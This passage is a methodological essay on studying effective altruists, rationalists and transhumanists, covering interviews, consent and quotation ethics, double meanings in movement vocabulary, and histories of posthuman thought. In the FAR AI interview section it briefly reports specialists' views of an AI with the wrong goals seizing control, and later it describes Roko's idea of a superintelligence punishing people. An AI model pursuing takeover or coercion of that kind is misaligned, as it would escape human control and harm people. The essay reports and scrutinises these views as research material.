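But she could not ask authors what they meant. In 2012 William MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists tend to start with global poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and often accept them. He may have been describing a pattern he had noticed, or one he wanted organisers to bring about. Asking him a decade later might not settle it, since he would have an obvious reason to say he was only describing what he saw. An interviewer could also ask people who ran student groups in 2012 what advice they received about newcomers.

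Gleiberman's case for observing silently also fits poorly with her observation that members perform effective altruism on the forum as well as discuss it. If so, forum posts will be frank about some things and guarded about others. A junior employee might hide doubts from a forum that future funders read, but admit them to an interviewer who promised anonymity.

She did occasionally ask organisations to clarify facts. In October 2022, she asked the Centre to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million, and a guesthouse for about £1.5 million. Someone asked why she wanted to know. She explained and then wrote again, but got no reply to either message, so she got the title deeds from the land registry. The Centre was plainly guarded about its property, but this is weak evidence of how an ordinary member would answer questions about their own beliefs.

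### Going to the meetings

For his doctoral thesis at the University of Warwick, *The Techno-centred Imagination*, MacFarlane (2018) studied people who advocate using technology to enhance human beings. He used multi-sited ethnography, in which the researcher follows people, an idea or a practice from place to place. He began with self-declared transhumanists, then followed the idea of enhancement to technology companies, futurist meetups and the Houses of Parliament. Over almost three years he spent about 250 hours observing, and joined 26 Facebook groups and three email lists. He interviewed 23 people, in either 19 or 21 interviews (the thesis gives both figures), and another ten answered a written survey.

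His access depended on a few helpful people. David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists, let him use the group's monthly meetings for research and introduced him to officers of the UK's small Transhumanist Party. He found a conference in Cambridge through the group's newsletter, and there he slept on a medical student's floor and came across rationalists and effective altruists. He also learned from the newsletter about RAAD Fest, a gathering in San Diego of people who hope to abolish ageing and death. He offered to cover it, and the organisers gave him a press pass.

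MacFarlane discovered early on that the word "transhumanist" was a poor way to find the people he wanted, because some avoided it and for some it carried a stigma. One informant emailed him that "the most interesting people often do not self-label as transhumanists". He changed his interviews so that anyone who rejected the label could answer parallel questions about "technological human enhancement". Someone searching a forum archive for "transhumanist" would miss these people and might never notice, because few people write posts to explain a label they don't use.

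The informant's remark is one person's opinion, and the informant may have called people "most interesting" partly because they were friends. MacFarlane met many people through public events and then through one another, which also favoured those who like an audience. He travelled to California with London Futurists he had become close to, which must have made introductions easier but may have made it harder to see the group as a stranger would. He acknowledges that his sites were mostly British and American. Because he spent only a short time at each, he relied more on formal interviews than a traditional ethnographer would.

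### Asking people what they think

Interviews can capture some opinions that never reach a forum. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report from the research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024 to collect views that specialists keep in their heads or share over lunch. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. The specialists were asked to answer from their own picture of the world and not to defer to anyone else's.

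The interviewees disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the familiar story of an AI with the wrong goals seizing control, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human power. They also criticised their own community, though they agreed on no single complaint. Some thought it relied too much on theoretical argument or had become too insular, and others thought it had helped to start an AI race by supporting the leading companies.

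Not every subject came up in every interview, so at least seven of the 17 interviewees accepted the takeover story, but as many as 15 may have (41% to 88%). The interviewer also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion. A sample chosen that way will contain more disagreement than a random one, which may account for some of the surprise.

The interviewer lists other biases. Everyone approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many respondents criticised MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but nobody from it was available, so the report contains the criticisms with little reply. One respondent, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR AI and commented on a draft. The interviews are still good evidence that specialists disagreed about basic questions in 2023, but they don't show how common each opinion was or what the same people think now.

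Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has done more recent fieldwork among people who build AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers from the leading AI companies, some of them friends and others strangers. She asked them, among other things, what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Sun concluded that most people she knows in the industry privately expect mass job losses within a few years.

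The question is clever because an employee asked about AI and employment in general can repeat the company's position, but few companies have a position on what to tell a particular teenager. Sun also heard things in casual conversation that people would be unlikely to post under their own names. At a workshop, one man told her he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about humans, whom he called "the monkeys", still being in charge. She thinks only a minority hold such views but finds it troubling that influential people are among them.

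Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether remarks like these were mostly posturing. Sun agreed that some were jokes, and gave the example of the "permanent underclass", the idea that people without a stake in AI companies will lose their economic power for good. She said most people who use the phrase don't literally believe it, but the fear behind it affects where they work. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley had told her that about half the friend's cohort were finishing early to join AI companies.

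Career choices are better evidence than a joke. But the Berkeley figure is second-hand, and very high salaries could explain it even if nobody feared an underclass. Sun thinks ordinary greed can't account for the scale of the movement. She could test this by asking people who turned down the jobs what they had expected to happen to them.

Nobody else can check her anonymous conversations, and readers can't tell whether two remarks came from the same person. Her social life also affects whom she hears from, so an engineer who goes straight home after work is less likely to appear in her notes than one who goes to parties.

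### Do coached answers make interviews worthless?

Gleiberman's reason for avoiding interviews would apply to anyone studying effective altruists. She cites more than a dozen guides that teach members how to talk about the movement, including one on what to say at parties. She says some cover interviews with researchers as well as journalists.

In an EA Forum post that illustrates the advice, the Centre offers to look into a journalist's past work, find out who else the journalist has contacted, and hold practice interviews. It recommends choosing one to three points in advance and raising them throughout the conversation. In a comment, the staff member who wrote the post advises people who are asked whether butter is blue not to repeat the question, because doing so produces a strange quotation. The staff member suggests saying that butter is white or yellow, or moving to a point they would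 like to see in print, even if it is unrelated.

A researcher who got an hour of answers like that would learn little beyond what the movement wants people to hear. But the advice is ordinary. In *How to Talk to Journalists*, a reporter who covers AI also tells people to settle on one to three points and repeat them in different words. The reporter describes how politicians steer television interviews back to their own message, but considers this too uncooperative for most conversations. The Centre and the reporter differ mainly in how willing they are to have people talk at all. The Centre warns members not to give interviews unprepared, while the reporter tells people to "just pick up the phone".

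Some members think the Centre's advice carries more force than ordinary advice. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, argued that the Centre had so much influence that its advice amounted to a policy for the whole movement, and reported hearing that one organisation had lost funding partly for being too friendly to the media. The post named neither the organisation nor the source, so the story is only a lead. In the replies, an employee of the Centre agreed that members had no obligation to follow its policy. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that the Centre had discouraged coverage around 2017-19 but had since become much keener on it.

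Refusals to be interviewed may distort research more than coached answers do. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Arepo that not talking to journalists was a healthy norm, like not smoking, and that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community regretted it. In *What to do if a reporter contacts you about FTX?*, Yudkowsky made "don't talk to reporters" his first rule, except for reporters whose work one knows to be accurate. He said he sometimes offered to answer questions off the record, but only one reporter had ever accepted.

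Other members have had different experiences. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded a German organisation for effective giving, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years, refused none of them and found every experience positive. He thought it helped that he mostly discussed charities for people alive today. If people who work on malaria agree to interviews more often than people who work on AI, a researcher who interviews whoever agrees will get the wrong idea of what the movement does.

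Gleiberman was right not to rely on interviews with spokespeople, but she had weaker grounds for interviewing nobody. The people FAR AI interviewed criticised their own movement at length, and several let the interviewer quote them by name. The interviewer already knew the field, so an outsider might have heard less. Former members and people who have left their jobs would have less reason to protect the movement, though some would have grievances.

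An interviewer can allow for coaching by reading the guides first and then asking questions they don't cover. Members have had the most practice at answering "What is effective altruism?", but they have to remember something to answer "Which charity did you stop giving to, and why?" The interviewer can also bring an old forum post and ask its author what prompted it, or ask whether anyone helped them prepare. If three people use the same unusual phrase, they may have learned it from the same guide, so counting them as three independent witnesses would be unwise.

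The reporter also describes two tricks that journalists save for the most important interviews. One is to bluff, for example by asking why the chief executive fired people to find out whether anyone was fired. An academic shouldn't do this, because people who agree to take part in research trust the researcher to be honest. The other is to repeat a question later in different words, which seems fair if the person is still free not to answer.

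Before starting, the researcher and the speaker need to agree on what the researcher may publish. The reporter recommends avoiding terms such as "off the record" and instead asking whether the researcher will name the speaker, and whether the researcher will quote or paraphrase. The reporter defines "off the record" to mean that a journalist can't directly use what was said. Sun withholds names but repeats what people told her, which seems closer to what journalists call "on background".

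Researchers could also measure how much people hold back when they speak under their own names. They could interview 40 people who have written about the same controversy, promise anonymity to a random half, and compare what each person says with what they had posted. If the anonymous half departed much further from their posts, that would suggest the others were holding back. If both halves departed equally, fear of being quoted would be a less likely explanation for the difference between speech and writing.

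### Consent, names and quotations

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) published ethical guidelines in 2002, 2012 and 2019, all listed on its *Ethics* page. The 2019 version, *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0*, is still current, and AoIR's *Reminder* (2026), a notice for a discussion held that August, mentions no later one. Version 3.0 extended the earlier advice to big data, AI and every stage of a project, including the protection of researchers themselves. A researcher who follows it will consider harm both when collecting posts and when deciding what to publish.

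In *Using data from the internet and social media in research* (2026), the London School of Economics (LSE) requires only that researchers credit the author when they use large, widely cited political blogs. For small blogs and discussion boards, where quotation might identify someone, the LSE says researchers should usually seek consent from the author or a moderator, sometimes even when the author uses a pseudonym.

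The EA Forum and LessWrong are somewhere between the two. In *Media attention on EA (again)*, a discussion from November 2022, Shakeel Hashim of the Centre told members that everything on the EA Forum was public and that journalists could and often would quote it. Members have therefore had fair warning, but a quotation can still hurt someone who had warning. An essay by MacAskill on the forum is much like a magazine article. A student's comment about burnout underneath it is closer to a conversation that happens to be in public. It makes more sense to decide by author and subject than by website. Here is one way to apply LSE's advice to these communities:

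| Material | Consent | Names and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Essay by a leader or on a widely read blog | Not needed | Name the author and quote exactly |
| Argument by a little-known forum user | Usually ask the author or a moderator before quoting | Paraphrase by default and leave out the username |
| Comment about the writer's health or private life | Ask the writer | Paraphrase, and change or omit identifying details |
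| Discussion in a members-only channel | Ask the moderators, and each person if the subject is sensitive | Follow the terms they agree to |
| Word counts from thousands of public posts | Not needed | Remove user details and report only totals |

Pseudonyms need particular care. Gleiberman prints a real name in brackets beside at least one LessWrong username. This does no harm if the user has openly connected the two, but a researcher should first confirm that they have and record where they did so. Some writers whose names are easy to discover still object to seeing them in print. In June 2020 Scott Alexander took Slate Star Codex offline because a *New York Times* reporter planned to publish his full name.

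Anyone can paste a verbatim quotation into a search engine and find the original post, even if the quotation appears without a username. LSE therefore recommends paraphrasing when the research allows it. However, this makes the research harder to check. Readers can follow Gleiberman's links to the originals, but they would have to take much more on trust in a study that paraphrased everything. A reasonable compromise is to quote leaders exactly, paraphrase ordinary members, and let reviewers see the originals in confidence.

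Paraphrasing doesn't guarantee anonymity either, because a job, a city and an unusual donation may together identify one person. The researcher can check by searching for those details before publication. *AoIR Ethics in Action* (Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that discussed, among other subjects, the risk of re-identifying users in research on Wikipedia.

Gleiberman writes that she considered the ethics of using material that people may have deleted on purpose, but she leaves the discussion out of her paper. Whether such use is fair depends partly on who deleted the material. An organisation that asks for donations can reasonably expect people to compare its old and new mission statements. A private person who deletes a comment has usually changed their mind or become embarrassed, and the researcher can count the comment without quoting it.

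Researchers also have to decide whether to announce themselves. LSE asks them to consider whether people on a platform expect to be observed, and whether an announcement would disrupt the conversation. Gleiberman's silence is easy to defend because the forum was public and its members knew that journalists were reading it, but it would be much harder to defend in a private Discord channel. If researchers can get consent only afterwards, LSE advises them to seek it as early as the study allows, and before publication at the latest.

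MacFarlane was open about being a researcher, gave interviewees an information sheet, and had them complete an agreement form. He accepted that he couldn't get full consent from everyone at a large meeting, so he tried to choose photographs that didn't show faces. He also sent interviewees their transcripts to approve. This guards against misquotation, but it also lets them withdraw the most revealing thing they said. A researcher who does this could report how many passages interviewees changed.

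### The researcher's own position

MacFarlane thought that being a white, middle-class, male academic helped him fit in, because many of the people he met were similar. At first he was cautiously optimistic about new technology, but he never felt committed to the movement's values. A woman, or an open opponent of life extension, might have had a different reception at the same meetings.

Members get access even more easily and need less explained to them, but they may not ask what people mean by familiar terms. Most of FAR AI's respondents took "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as Toby Ord defines it. Some talked about takeover and others about permanent damage to society. An outsider would probably have asked each of them what they meant. Former members such as Torres know the vocabulary and have seen how people behave in private, but they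 have to explain why they left, which can colour how they remember their time as members.

Journalists face pressure from their own profession. Sun says her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing when she writes about what AI can do. She also says other journalists mock colleagues who take existential risk seriously. She tries to interview people from every side of an issue. Sometimes she gives a draft to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asks whether each group she has quoted would consider it fair. This may catch an obvious slant, but the model's answer is only a guess at how effective altruists or trade unionists would react. Showing a few of them the passages about themselves would be a better test.

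Members of these communities often respond uninvited, because they read what outsiders write about them and many like to argue. Their replies can contain evidence that a researcher could not have found alone. In his post on media policy, Arepo described a hotel in Blackpool where effective altruists could live for free. An *Economist* journalist wanted to visit, but a friend strongly advised against it because of the Centre's policy, and they turned the journalist away at the door. The resulting article ended with a neighbour complaining about the noise.

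The friend, Holly Morgan, then posted a ten-point account that quoted messages from the time. She had been running three retreats and was exhausted. She feared that publicity would attract freeloaders, and she and her friends had had mixed experiences with journalists. She had also told the journalist that the hotel couldn't receive visitors, but he came anyway. Arepo corrected the post to say that her advice came mostly from her own experience, but still thought the episode counted against the Centre's approach.

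A researcher who had copied only the original post would have seen a clear example of the Centre keeping the press out. Morgan's messages suggest that the Centre had less influence than that, but still some, since she had sent the hotel's owner and guests a link to its advice. Before publishing, researchers can seek corrections like hers by sending a summary of the facts to people on each side of a dispute. They should make clear that they will fix errors but won't let anyone veto the conclusions.

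## Reading the texts closely: vocabulary, audience and stories of the future

Members of a movement can use the same words for years while meaning different things by them. Close reading is a way to find out whether they have. The researcher chooses a recurring phrase, such as "doing the most good", collects as many uses of it as possible, and sorts them by date and intended audience. The researcher then proposes an interpretation that would explain the pattern and searches the texts again for uses that contradict it.

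Going back to the texts is the hard part, because by then the researcher has an interpretation to protect, and almost any new text can seem to fit it. It helps to write down beforehand what a contradicting text would look like. Someone who thinks effective altruists kept quiet about AI in public might write "a leaflet for newcomers from before 2016 that lists AI alongside malaria as a cause". If no leaflet could count against the interpretation, leaflets that fit it are weak evidence for it.

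A word can also have associations that its users didn't intend. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, two critics say they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means, and they regret that the field ignores existentialist philosophy. The first claim is worth testing because a single counterexample would refute it. But even if it is true, it doesn't show that the field is confused about its subject. Bostrom defined "existential risk" in 2002, and people can use a defined term clearly without studying the other meanings of its words, as engineers do with "stress".

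### One principle, two audiences

Gleiberman argues that effective altruists write in two registers. Their public-facing writing, in popular books and the press, is mostly about giving to charities that help the world's poor. Their core writing, mostly on the forums, is about AI and other existential risks. She thinks most academics and journalists read only the public-facing writing, so they were surprised in 2022 when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* and the movement suddenly seemed to care about AI.

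One of her clearest examples is "impartiality", the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally. In public-facing writing, it comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins their shoes. Singer argues that a child dying of hunger far away has the same claim on us. Gleiberman writes that committed members use the word mainly for distance in time. They hold that people born a million years from now matter as much as people alive today, and that their interests should usually come first because there may be vastly more of them.

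She sets out a table of such double meanings, which includes these:

| Phrase | For the public | For committed members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they were born | People matter equally whenever they are born |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Expected-value estimates that start from personal judgements of probability |
| The most pressing problems | Poverty, preventable disease, factory farming | Unsafe AI and biotechnology, technological stagnation |
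| Doing good | Helping the poor and vulnerable | Helping future populations by supporting effective altruists' work |

The row on "evidence and reason" is more convincing than the row on impartiality, because its two meanings can conflict. An expected-value estimate multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability, so a research institute with no measured results may still score very well. A donor who took "evidence" to mean randomised trials could reasonably feel misled if the money went to that institute. The two meanings of impartiality don't conflict in this way. Someone who counts future people equally will normally count distant people equally too, so this may be one principle with two applications.

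Sorting the uses by date and audience also reveals some that don't fit. For the version about time, Gleiberman cites texts including a 2017 page on 80,000 Hours' public website and an interview that MacAskill gave to a journalist in 2022. The idea is also older than the movement. Gleiberman (2023) notes in a companion paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better*, that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that it was "temporally parochial" to deny future generations equal value.

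So the version about time was never reserved for insiders. Her claim is more plausible if it means that newcomers in the movement's early years were much more likely to meet the argument about distance first. To measure the difference, someone would have to count both versions in introductory talks and leaflets from each year.

### How the same words can do different work

Gleiberman borrows three concepts to explain how a phrase can serve two audiences. One is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's "tactical polyvalence", which means that people can use the same formula for different and even opposite purposes. Her example, from the scholar Jessica Whyte, is the language of protecting women and children. Aid workers use it when they help people escape a war, and governments use it to justify the military action those people are escaping.

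"Frame appropriation" means taking over an established way of presenting an issue and redefining it from within, instead of inventing a rival. "Glittering generalities", a term from a 1939 study of propaganda, are vague words that nearly everyone approves of, such as "good". The speaker leaves the meaning open, and listeners fill it in from the examples they hear. Unlike someone who appropriates a frame, who has a specific alternative meaning in mind, a speaker who uses a glittering generality may have none, and can later deny having meant anything in particular. Gleiberman admits that the two are hard to separate in practice.

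She also describes a "credibility bridge". Because the words stay the same, a recruit can move in small steps from malaria charities to AI research without noticing a break. Her mocking example starts with the thought that it is good to help others and ends with someone becoming an investment banker to pay for AI researchers' personal assistants, so that humanity can colonise the galaxy.

But any careful argument also moves in small steps from what the listener already accepts, as Yudkowsky recommended in a 2007 essay that she quotes. She concludes that people who cross the bridge are mostly "being indoctrinated into a belief system", not learning anything. To know that, she would have to examine the steps and show which are false or unsupported, and she can't do that by analysing vocabulary.

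### Deliberate strategy and sincere belief

Gleiberman also says that the two versions of effective altruism result from "a deliberate strategy". In her account, this strategy keeps the movement's public image uncontroversial and introduces newcomers to the core ideas gradually, as in the Centre for Effective Altruism's funnel model. Yet she has "no doubt" that everyone working in the movement's name sincerely believes they are doing good.

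These claims are compatible. Someone who sincerely thinks AI is the greatest danger may, for that reason, talk about malaria until listeners trust them. Members who complained of a "bait-and-switch" were objecting to a lack of openness, which they could do without doubting anyone's good intentions.

Gleiberman's best evidence comes from posts in which members discuss what to say in public. In 2011 a high-school student on the Felicifia forum said that High Impact Careers, soon to become 80,000 Hours, always seemed to talk about "lives saved". The user Utilitymonster replied that this was exactly right, and that the organisation should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Utilitymonster claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. Gleiberman found this credible because Giving What We Can's founders posted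 on the same forum and never questioned the claim.

Others gave similar advice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only insofar as it eventually brought more people to "the actual plot". In 2015 he said existential risk could not be the movement's public face. The same year, Scott Alexander wrote that even people like him who supported AI-risk charities agreed that they "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". When asked in 2018 about the fundraising organisation Raising for Effective Giving, Jonas Vollmer said it prioritised the long-term future but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". These remarks are valuable because the writers were mostly advising allies and had little reason to invent a strategy that made them look bad.

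Gleiberman also quotes members who disagreed. In 2016 Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, wasn't sure that malaria nets should be the public face, and suggested topics between nets and AI, such as biosecurity. In 2017 Ozy Brennan, who later wrote the reply to Torres, urged members to just say which cause they thought best. Brennan complained that many introductory articles used poverty examples even when their authors gave only to MIRI.

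Newcomers' experiences varied too. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, agreed with the core members about the far future but felt uneasy that so much of the public material was about something else. He recalled that the material did mention AI, but less prominently. A user called Jeremy came for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism, but wrote in 2022 of never having felt "duped or bait-and-switched".

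Yudkowsky's 2015 post is also weaker evidence of a shared strategy than it first appears. He began with "As I've said repeatedly", which suggests that not everyone was following his advice. His warning that "putting AI in there" would be self-defeating suggests that some members were doing it or wanted to.

### Rival explanations

A member who replied to Gleiberman on the EA Forum thought the ambiguity was inherent in the idea of doing the most good with limited resources. The best use of those resources may be supporting GiveWell's charities or economic growth if we assume that nobody can usefully influence the far future, or reducing existential risk if we assume that people can and that nothing matters more. The member admitted that this made the movement awkward to describe, and thought it important not to imply that it supported only one of these causes.

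This explains how one definition can cover both malaria and AI, but not why speakers chose malaria as their public example so much more often, or why Utilitymonster told them to.

Some of the pattern may come from people changing their minds. MacAskill says the thought of improving the lives of unknown future people "initially left me cold", and that he took a long time to come round to longtermism. A 2017 survey report by Hurford and Barnett found that new effective altruists typically started with poverty and took up other causes later. If leaders did the same, their early writing about poverty reflected what they thought at the time.

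However, Gleiberman found posts from 2010 and 2012 in which MacAskill spoke approvingly of existential risk as a cause. These posts don't refute his account, since he may have approved of the cause for years before putting it first, but they leave little time for him to have been unenthusiastic about it after co-founding Giving What We Can in 2009. Toby Ord, the other co-founder, fits the explanation less well. Ord recalls that Bostrom introduced him to existential risk in 2003, probably on the day they met. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can.

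A division of labour between organisations might explain why Ord talked about poverty. Giving What We Can asked its early members to fight poverty in developing countries, so anyone who spoke for it would talk about poverty, just as a cancer charity's spokesman talks about cancer whatever else worries him. The same may be true of the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the organisation's first American chapter in 2010 and talked to the press about poverty. In 2011 his essay on existential risk won a contest run by Bostrom's institute, so he was not hiding his interest in the subject.

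But a division of labour can't explain the advice about High Impact Careers, because Utilitymonster said in the same exchange that it wasn't specifically about poverty, as Giving What We Can was. It also doesn't explain Vollmer's organisation, because by his account its priorities differed from those of the charities that were easiest to raise money for.

### Which texts would decide it

Dated documents could help separate these explanations. If the leaders had a common strategy, we would expect to find plans from before about 2015 for staff to lead with poverty and bring in AI later. If they changed their minds, their private notes and donations should have changed at about the same time as their public writing. Brennan's complaint suggests a direct check, comparing each introductory article from 2012 to 2017 with its author's donations in the same year.

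If a division of labour is the explanation, we would expect the same person to have spoken about poverty for one organisation and existential risk for another in the same months, to equally public audiences. If the breadth of the definition explains everything, we would expect the drafts of a popular book such as MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) to contain no notes about keeping AI out of sight. Most such documents, where they exist, are private.

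One public document suggests that the advice changed. In 2019 EA Hub, a resource site for local groups, told organisers that poverty and animal welfare were easier to discuss than AI, but that mentioning only the less controversial causes "might be misleading". Gleiberman summarises this as advice to avoid the perception of a bait-and-switch, which reflects the guide's concern about how newcomers would feel but leaves out its concern that the omission itself might mislead them.

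Gleiberman also goes further than her quotations support in some of her other summaries. In 2021 Habryka wrote that his "primary reason" for not devoting the movement entirely to longtermism was that doing so would violate implicit promises to the outside world. Gleiberman reports this as his only reason, and as a concern about how the public perceives the movement. Keeping a promise is a different concern, because someone who cared only about perception could break the promise whenever nobody was looking.

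Gleiberman accuses leaders of revising history by saying *now* that evidence was never important. Her first example is a remark by GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky that he had never believed evidence was the only path to doing the most good. But he said this in January 2013, at a board meeting whose recording is public, when the Centre was less than a year old. The remark is therefore poor evidence that leaders rewrote the history later, though it better supports her other claim, that they held such views from the start.

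Gleiberman has shown that influential members cared about existential risk from the beginning, and that between 2011 and 2015 several of them wanted to keep it in the background. She hasn't shown that they all agreed, or that the people who ran the main organisations adopted the advice as policy. Her evidence is weakest for her conclusion that the founders considered poverty relief "merely a first step" in converting recruits. Yudkowsky said something like this about his own view, but he didn't run the Centre or GiveWell. MacAskill says that the organisation he co-founded in 2009 has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for bed nets, deworming and other causes. The donors may have believed in bed nets more than some leaders did, but the size of that sum is a reason to doubt that poverty relief was only a way to win recruits.

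### Transhumanism as a charitable cause

In "Doing transhumanism better", Gleiberman looks for the origins of the core vocabulary and calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that by the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarianism had become a liability to transhumanists who wanted academics to take them seriously. In a 2002 strategy document, James Hughes urged them to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. Gleiberman calls the result "transhumanitarianism", the presentation of transhumanist aims as a humanitarian mission.

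Some transhumanists promised to save lives. In 2002 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which was trying to build superintelligent AI, asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" In 2006 the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey pointed out that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that young people almost never die of. He argued that helping to cure ageing would save more lives than any other work, including feeding the starving.

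In 2003, Bostrom calculated that if humanity settled the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner, more than 10²⁹ additional people could live. He concluded that utilitarians should still give preventing existential catastrophes priority over speeding up technology, because a catastrophe could stop the settlement from ever happening, which would prevent far more people from living than any delay would.

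These texts are good evidence about vocabulary. Five years before GiveWell opened, transhumanists were already asking where a donation would do the most good, so they can't have learned the question from effective altruists. The texts are weaker evidence of a Trojan horse, because that would require a plan. Hughes was advising transhumanists a decade before the Centre existed. Some people belonged to both movements. Pablo Stafforini, for instance, founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003 and later became MacAskill's research assistant. But people can bring ideas from one movement to another without carrying out anyone's plan.

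Gleiberman also interprets transhumanists' warnings about AI as "inoculation", admitting a project's flaws in advance so that critics have less to attack. This might fit a company that advertises its safety work while building AI, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky well today, because he wants AI development stopped. And if both praise of AI and warnings about it count as promotion, nothing anyone writes can contradict the interpretation.

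### Three posthuman futures

Historians of political thought have read many of the same writers with a different question in mind. They ask what kind of future transhumanists imagined, and who was supposed to bring it about. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American sources since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and artificial superintelligence. She distinguishes three conceptions of the posthuman future, and links them to different liberal ideas of what drives history:

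- **Promethean:** individuals use technology to remake themselves, with unlimited liberty to do so.
- **Spontaneous:** markets bring together scattered knowledge and produce an order that nobody designed.
- **Scalar:** people rationally add up everyone's interests over the very long term.

In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier describe writers who make these ideas more concrete. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, started from liberating individual bodies and expected computer networks to make governments obsolete. Max More drew on the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and thought the market coordinated people better than any state. His collaborator Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, proposed a community called Extropia in international waters. Bostrom, by contrast, wants states to cooperate against existential risks. He has also discussed a "singleton",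 a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which might be an AI.

Not every writer fits a single type. More's enthusiasm for transforming oneself is at least as Promethean as it is spontaneous. But the types help a reader see that two people can use the same image for different purposes, as More and Bostrom do with space settlement. More hoped to escape governments, and looked forward to settling space partly because he expected Earth to remain "statist" and wanted somewhere to try other ways of living. For Bostrom, who hopes governments will work together, space settlement increases the number of possible future lives, and so how much would be lost if humanity died out first.

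Bell and Taillandier start their history earlier than most, with two British socialists. In 1924 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that embryos would one day grow outside the womb. Five years later the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people who would spend their first 60 to 120 years "in dancing, poetry and lovemaking" before acquiring mechanical senses and limbs. Both men thought that humanity would have to abolish capitalism to reach these futures. Since then, the movement's centre has shifted from Britain to the United States and its politics from socialism to liberalism, and it now places its hopes in computing as well as biology.

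Bell and Taillandier call transhumanism an "ideological constellation". Most transhumanists believe that changing human nature matters more than redesigning institutions, and they give a leading role to a scientific or economic elite, but they disagree about property, the state and equality. These disagreements complicate Gleiberman's talk of a "transhumanist agenda". Someone who traces an AI policy back to transhumanism needs to say whose version they mean, since Bernal, More and Bostrom would have wanted very different policies.

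In a companion essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier sorts posthuman visions into libertarian, liberal and conservative ones. The word "conservative" suits those who mainly want to protect intelligence and civilisation from existential risk, even though they expect posthumans. Bell and Taillandier make a similar point about Bostrom, who imagines revolutionary technology but would leave states and capitalism largely in place.

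These histories rely mostly on prominent writers. A random sample of messages about the future from the Extropians list could show how often other members expected individuals, markets or a coordinating authority to bring that future about.

### Prophecy and religion

Transhumanists hope to end suffering and death, and people worried about AI fear the end of the world, so many readers have compared both groups to religious believers. Gleiberman writes that transhumanists reject theism as irrational while their own project is "saturated with religious symbolism".

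An anthropologist who studies apocalyptic thinking about AI went to a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain in 2016. The 50 or 60 attendees, mostly young white men, discussed how technology could abolish suffering. One speaker told them that writing journal articles was not enough. The anthropologist thought this resembled prophecy, in which a speaker condemns the present, describes what is coming and tells listeners what they must do. On this view, the predictions are also a commentary on what is wrong with people now, and that commentary can matter even if the predictions never come true.

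The anthropologist called the mood at the conference "existential hope" and found "existential despair" on LessWrong. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Some users said they had come across the same idea in Sunday school as children. Others compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

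The comparison with Pascal's wager suggests an objection to Roko's argument. A traditional reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and some of them might punish people for believing. Similarly, a future AI might punish the people who *did* help to create it. The comparison also suggests that the idea may have upset people who weren't religious partly because of a religious upbringing. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, about 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without any. If upbringing contributed to the fear, users from religious families should have found Roko's post more disturbing than others did, and a survey could test this.

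Still, one conference and one thread are limited evidence about whole communities. Roko's post is famous largely because it was strange and Yudkowsky tried to suppress it.

*A Cult of Technoscience?* (Huber, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, analysed the programmes of the transhumanist parties in the United States and Germany. Huber found stories of salvation in them and named the two main visions "Paradise (Lost)" and "Technology = Magic". She also found that the German party presented itself as a teacher and the American one as an "outlaw-gentleman". A common religious pattern can't explain that difference, so a reader would also have to look at the politics of the two countries.

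Sometimes the comparison is only a label. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, links ideas about superintelligence to magical thinking and religiosity, and repeats "the rapture of the geeks", a derisive name for the singularity. Readers can learn from the phrase that some critics find the idea ridiculous, but not which step in the reasoning is wrong or how people who accept it will behave. Brennan asked whether the TESCREAL label is informative, and the same question applies to this one too.

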